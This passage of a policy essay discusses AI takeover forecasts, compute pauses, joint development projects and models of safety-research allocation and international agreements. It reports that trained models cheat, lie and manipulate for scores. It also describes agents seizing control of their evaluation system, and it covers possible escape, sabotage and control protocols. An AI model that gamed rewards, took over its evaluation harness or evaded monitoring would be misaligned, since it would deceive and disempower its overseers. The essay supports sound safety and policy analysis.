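Christiano said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the US military. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at roughly even. He hopes it is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, but he thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

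His argument requires that AI systems both want control and can take it. On wanting control, he argues that current training produces models that want high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents took control of the system running their evaluation, but they had no ambition to go further and did not treat people as obstacles.

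On the second, he expects AI to automate machine learning research much as it has begun to automate mathematics, where he says progress in October exceeded that of the previous decade. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by compute, but points out that it gets far more investment. He cited a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each, on which AI systems did acceptable work less than 2 percent of the time a year ago and about 40 percent now. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he raised his estimated probability of a sustained acceleration from a half to about two-thirds over two months, based on what he called low-confidence data.

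Christiano's estimates of the danger rose over the same period. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said in a November interview that the one-year risk was more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He stresses that these are subjective judgements with no model behind them. Part of the rise comes from METR's report on Anthropic, so it shares that report's weaknesses. The evidence from mathematics comes from a field where answers are unusually easy to check.

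Christiano also discusses the next 6 to 12 months, but as a period of risk, while people who rely on the critical period hope to use those months to become safe. He wants developers to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. A pause would lengthen the critical period, but it would need better security first because of the risk of theft.

### Which danger each date refers to

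Forecasts about dangerous AI often concern different abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A criminal could do great damage with such a model, and a misaligned model could use its hacking skills to escape a test environment. But an AI system that can break into computers can't necessarily defeat governments that notice and respond.

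IFP distinguishes several serious risks of automated research. New abilities could favour attackers over defenders in areas such as engineered viruses, companies could lose control of their models, and one company could gain too much power. Alignment research mainly addresses the loss of control.

| Ability | Date or estimate | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks at OpenAI's Critical level | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI |
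| AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 | OpenAI |
| Automating the whole AI research process | About 50 percent by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo |
| Doing over 99 percent of AI research tasks | By 2032 | METR's simple forecast, cited by IFP |
| Superintelligence | Possible within two to three years of June 2026 | Irving |
| Systems that humanity would struggle to defeat | A real chance 6 to 18 months from October 2026 | Christiano |

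Christiano gave the last estimate before his lectures, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He also expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. That could happen before anyone has shown that those reviews can be trusted.

AI is already capable of dangerous cyberattacks, and people are now protected mostly by restricted access to the model. Whether automated alignment research will come before AI capable of a takeover is still uncertain, and the two companies' own plans leave little time for it. Suppose that OpenAI's AI researcher arrives on schedule in March 2028 and is the first that can handle alignment questions that have no score. If systems that people couldn't defeat arrived in April 2028, the end of Christiano's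 range, the new researcher would have one month to do its work, plus whatever delay people had managed to arrange.

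## What a joint project could add

A joint project would probably help alignment most by letting developers slow down together for longer than one could alone. A company that slows down by itself can do so only until its rivals catch up. Pooling chips adds less than it seems to, because a joint project starts with the chips its members already had.

### What pooling changes at each step

Suppose four companies have 100,000 chips each and use 3 percent of them for safety, roughly the share estimated earlier for Anthropic. If they merge, the joint project has 12,000 chips for safety, the same total as before.

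The merger helps most with experiments that are too big for one member. Suppose it takes 9,000 chips for a month to test whether a repair survives the full training of a frontier model. A company working alone would have to use its whole safety budget for three months. The joint project would finish in about three weeks, and all four members would have the answer. They would also avoid duplicating work. If the four companies separately built tests like those for Anthropic's ten failures, for example, each would have to check a couple of thousand items by hand.

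Members would gain many more chips for safety research by agreeing to reallocate those they have. If all four raised safety's share of their chips from 3 to 25 percent, which none could easily do alone, safety would have 100,000 chips instead of 12,000. Progress would still rise by less than the number of chips. With eight times the agents and experiment compute but the same people reviewing results, the earlier three-input formula gives 3.6 times the progress at r = −0.2 and 2.4 times at r = −1.

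The extra agents also need different ideas, and agents from several companies might vary more than copies of one model. Pooling helps least with questions that have no agreed score. Neither Leike's team at Anthropic nor the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran out of compute, so another company's chips would not have made either effort succeed. Another company's researchers might have, but a merger would not add to the field's few hundred specialists.

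A joint project could check results better, because it would have reviewers from several companies and models that were trained separately. Suppose one company's auditing model misses a fault 20 percent of the time. If another company's auditor also misses it 20 percent of the time and makes independent mistakes, both miss it only 4 percent of the time. If half of each auditor's misses come from something both models learned from the same text, both miss it about 11 percent of the time, and adding a third auditor of the same kind lowers that only to about 10 percent. The project keeps even this smaller advantage only if its members keep training separate models.

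The main benefit of removing rivals is more time. In the harder version of the previous section's imaginary project, no number of chips alone was enough, but four times as many chips plus a nine-month pause would have been.

### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China arrange a much longer delay. Governments follow a policy called Plan A and postpone superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The announcement presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

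In one proposed scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. Most other countries join them in a consortium by 2030, according to ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Until 2035, AI spreads through the economy, but developers hold it to the level of top human experts. They keep that cap until 2039 while researchers work out how to train honest AI systems reliably and verify that they have succeeded. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes how the inspections would work. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

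Plan A relies on automated alignment research. Developers first build strong systems for controlling AIs they don't fully trust, in which independently trained models monitor one another and teams of people keep testing the defences by attacking them. They then train AI systems at the level of top human experts to be honest and cooperative, even if the developers can't yet guarantee this in every situation. Vast numbers of these systems do alignment research, with the aim of developing successors that people can understand much better or even prove safe. If this research fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

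This is the bootstrapping plan with years to carry it out. Unlike a merger, it has countries share rules and findings but leaves development to many companies. Plan A proposes that all AI research be public and that dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, frontier training centres would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

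Overall, Kokotajlo expects people will not solve these problems in time. Semafor's *View* column comments that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", since it needs political leaders to set aside politics and self-interest at the same moment.

### Rules one country could start with

In August the AI Futures Project proposed steps that the US government could take before any deal with China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options:

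- A temporary stop. Companies would have to spend all their compute serving outside customers, which leaves none for training better models.
- Minimum shares. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. At most 5 percent would remain for capability research.
- An age limit. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
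- A monthly risk ceiling. Several outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it.

The proposal is to start with the simplest rule needed, choosing either the minimum shares or the age limit, and move to the ceiling when competent assessors exist.

The minimum shares would require large changes at the companies. Gan calculates from Anthropic's IPO filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Free users would also count towards the 70 percent, but Anthropic would probably still have to more than double the compute it uses to serve people outside the company.

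A regulator who requires companies to do safety research has to tell it apart from capability research, and most research is probably a mixture of the two. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish the code and results. A company that used compute meant for safety research on capability research would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Anyone could spot an obvious violation, and auditors would mostly check that the company had published the work.

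Companies might respond by keeping their safety researchers away from the newest production code to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less useful. Auditors could therefore approve exceptions for things such as code that exposes a model's design. The requirement would start at about 5 percent, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise towards 25 percent if it seemed to be producing safety results.

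This solution depends on competition. If the leading companies merged, they would share the gains from capability research anyway, and publication would deter them only as far as they feared rivals outside the project. A merged project would need another way to tell safety research from capability research. One way, mentioned in the August proposals, is for auditors to confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models.

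The age limit delays when an AI system could sabotage research or pass its own aims to the next model. But unless regulators made an exception for safety work, alignment researchers would have to use old models too. Claude took on so much more of Anthropic's research during 2026 that, under a nine-month limit, alignment researchers would have lost most of the recent improvement. The project would like an exception for safety work but would drop it if companies exploited it.

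The risk ceiling would be tied most closely to what makes AI dangerous. Under a ceiling, a company could move faster if it made its systems safer, and it would have a reason to withdraw a model it caught misbehaving. As an example, the project imagines that a full-speed race would carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. In this example, the ceiling could reduce the chance to 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China, with each of three leading companies running a risk of about 1 percent a month. Over 18 months, the three companies' combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or 42 percent. For one joint project under the same ceiling, the risk would be 17 percent. The true difference is probably smaller, because the companies use similar methods and their risks overlap, and because a single project with all their chips could advance faster.

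Governments might want to promise both a ceiling on risk and a maximum delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that meeting a tight ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge before the deadline. To make both promises, a government would need to know the minimum that safety research will achieve by then, which nobody knows.

### A model of how to divide the chips

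*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI lab should divide its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The reference lab gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and completes the takeoff in 18 months.

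Danger comes from having a capable model in use, which adds risk every month, and from training a more capable one, which adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

danger = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)]

At the reference share of 5 percent, the bracket equals 1. A year's research then adds 1.03 to S, which cuts all later danger to 36 percent of what it would have been. At a share of 20 percent, the lab learns 1.5 times as fast, and a year's research cuts later danger to 21 percent. Half of the reference lab's learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns some things by studying the models it has deployed.

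Gan then limits customers' losses to about two months' worth of the services they would have received, and searches for the division of compute with the lowest risk. Within that limit, the best rule that takes chips only from customers starts with more than a third of compute in safety, then reduces that share in steps, returning to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. Early safety research reduces risk most for a given loss to customers, because it protects against everything that follows and because customers lose less while models are weak and chips are few. Capability research keeps its 50 percent throughout, so capability progress isn't delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower.

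The rule cuts the total danger, H, by 49 percent in both cases. The probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is P = 1 − e^(−H), so how safe the outcome looks depends on the starting figure, which is a judgement. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the 40 percent all come from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan chose the value of 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The model can't be evidence that safety research works, because Gan built that assumption into it.

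It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because AI at that level would help people align its successors. When Gan tried a version in which the danger continues, a fixed division of the chips with the same limit on customers' losses left a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan describes all these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. Claude derived the algebra and wrote the simulation code under Gan's direction, and Gan checked the results.

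In the equation for learning, safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the number of chips. If four labs merged and kept the 5 percent share, they would therefore learn exactly as fast as each had learned alone. A lab that doubled its chips every six months, as Gan assumes, would not learn any faster either.

That seems too pessimistic for scored tasks, where more chips let agents try more methods, at least until the returns flatten. Gan also considers a version of the model where the part of learning that needs compute grows with the square root of the number of chips. Four merged labs would then learn 1.5 times as fast as one. Even in this version of the model, which favours pooling, the merger would add about 0.8 to S over 18 months, less than the 1.03 from a 12-month pause with no extra chips. The pause would also deliver the knowledge before the dangerous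 part began.

The model doesn't include labs sharing what they learn. If four labs learned entirely different things and published all of them, each would have four times the knowledge without pooling any chips. Their findings would overlap in practice, but sharing as separate companies could still be worth more than merging.

### How long rivals could keep an agreement

The companion paper on agreements between countries adds a rival country, the follower, that is six months behind the leader. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. That contribution disappears as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe in either country under different policies, assuming the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes its takeoff.

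| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk, follower races | 97% |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research, follower races | 87% |
| Leader gives 5% of compute to capability and 25% to safety, follower races | 41% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months but continues safety research, follower races | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and continue safety research | 27% |
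| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% |

The ceiling and the age limit make matters worse when only the leader follows them. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up while both countries have very dangerous models. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late because the risk is highest then and the AI systems available for alignment research are most capable. If Gan is right, slowing down late is a good idea only when the rival must follow the same rule, which is a strong argument for a joint arrangement.

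For a one-year pause, the agreement itself lowers the risk only from 29 to 27 percent. The larger benefit is that both countries can pause for a second year, which the leader can't do alone without the follower overtaking it. But the 7 percent depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere. If the follower's own takeoff stays dangerous until it finishes, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's speed, so the leader could probably help by sharing its alignment findings.

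Either country might secretly continue. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if nobody discovers it in time, and 1.0 if the other country finds out and resumes the race. If q is the chance of discovery, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5

so q has to be at least 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every breach to deter one, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

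Inspectors have to find a breach before the cheating country catches up, and they have less time to do so as the pause goes on. Both countries keep buying chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, but after two years it would need only 5.7. Inspections therefore have to become more intense, and in the example they cost more than the agreement is worth to either country after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can never begin.

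Alignment research can make an agreement last longer. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable. This makes cheating less tempting and makes the countries willing to pay more for inspections. In Gan's example, the agreement ends at month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

Plan A needs its cap to last five years, longer than any of these figures. It also lets companies everywhere catch up, and Gan finds that agreements between more equal rivals end sooner. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the baseline cost of inspection. Plan A relies on a harsher deterrent, mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's computing capacity. Gan's dates come from payoffs chosen for illustration,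 so they aren't a forecast that Plan A would fail. But they suggest that a long pause would have to limit the growth of compute or keep making inspections cheaper.

### Objections to relying on a pause

MIRI argued in November 2025 against counting on a short pause combined with automated alignment research, and would rather see countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development. The main question is how much alignment work has to happen in sequence. If that work takes about a year, as in the imaginary project, a modest agreement gives enough time. If it takes 25 years, as in Soares's example, all of Gan's agreements last less than an eighth as long. Plan A would let the pause continue until alignment is solved, but in the 25-year case that would require an agreement that rivals could keep for decades.

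Nobody can know in advance how long the serial work will take, so instead of promising to restart on a fixed date, a project would be safer tying the restart to evidence, such as a safety assessment that outside reviewers accept. The governments would then have to resist accepting a weak assessment when waiting became expensive.

Safety research can also advance capability, as RLHF did. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 percent of compute for published safety research would advance capability as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. That would raise the companies' effective capability effort from 5 to 10 percent. If the 5 percent guess is about right and progress grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, development would still be slowed, but to 45 percent of full speed instead of 32 percent.

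Gan also examined a regulator who has to fix the division of chips before learning how safety research works. Under the customer limit described above, not knowing how productive the research is adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk. If the research might also advance capability, the added risk could be as much as 5.9 points. Before setting a share, a joint project should therefore try to measure how much its alignment work speeds up capability, for example by testing whether published safety results improve a model built without them.

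A pause can also make a later race more dangerous. Chips pile up while nobody uses them for capability research, so a race that started after the agreement collapsed could be extremely fast. The AI Futures Project calls these chips dry tinder, and it proposed destroying compute partly for this reason. One reply is that people would also know much more about alignment by then, which could matter more than the speed. In Gan's model, an early pause can lower risk even if nobody learns anything, because the lab can use the stockpiled chips to get through the dangerous levels faster. But Gan assumes that each gain in capability is equally risky at any speed. If speed itself is dangerous, for example because people can't review the work quickly enough, the model leaves out the main problem.

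In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down is worth its costs, partly because governments may regulate badly. If AI research becomes severely risky, they would reward companies for moving resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. They also want to develop verification technology now, so that countries that distrust each other could reach an agreement later. That preparation would be useful for almost any joint project.

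### The dangers of one central project

Merging the leading developers would end the race between them, but it would also give whoever ran the merged project enormous power. Successful alignment research would increase that power, because the systems would do what those people wanted. Fist and colleagues require that any policy not concentrate power in a small set of companies. One reader of the Plan A announcement suspects that it overlooks the most likely outcome. In this reader's view, a government that believed in superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would not leave the technology in private hands, and could take over the companies.

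If a single project's safety assessment were wrong, there would also be no independent developer with different results that might expose the mistake. A thief who broke in would get everything, and the AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign state's hackers. One project would have fewer sites to defend and could afford better security, but its members would have to put that security in place before they pooled their models and methods.

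Some safeguards follow from the earlier sections. Members could keep at least two separately trained families of models and require each to audit the other. They could also give outside reviewers the records behind a safety assessment as well as its conclusions, as Anthropic did for METR, and publish more of the evidence than Anthropic allowed. A named person should have the authority to withdraw a model that misbehaves, and should be protected from dismissal for using it. Separate companies could adopt all of these safeguards under common rules without merging.

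The members would also have to write down how much compute they owe to alignment research. To avoid the confusion over OpenAI's 20 percent, their agreement would need to state what total the share is taken from, over what period auditors measure it, and who may reduce it. According to Gan, Anthropic's figure for the share of its research compute that goes to safety rests on best-effort labels for a single week. Even a willing company would therefore need better records before anyone could enforce such a rule.

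Simple rules are harder to abuse than rules that depend on judgement. A minimum share of compute is the same for every company, and an auditor can check whether a company has met it. A risk ceiling depends on assessors' opinions, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked, and a company could press the assessors to call its systems safe. The August proposals therefore include averaging several assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company. They also include AI auditors that could inspect a company's secrets without carrying them away, because the company could wipe their memories afterwards. These auditors would have to be trustworthy, so this safeguard becomes stronger only as alignment research succeeds.

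As of late 2026, the closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September. They agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, have independent auditors assess their controls, and put a board committee in charge. As Gan notes, the accord reserves no compute for safety research and doesn't specify whether any should be taken from customers or capability research.
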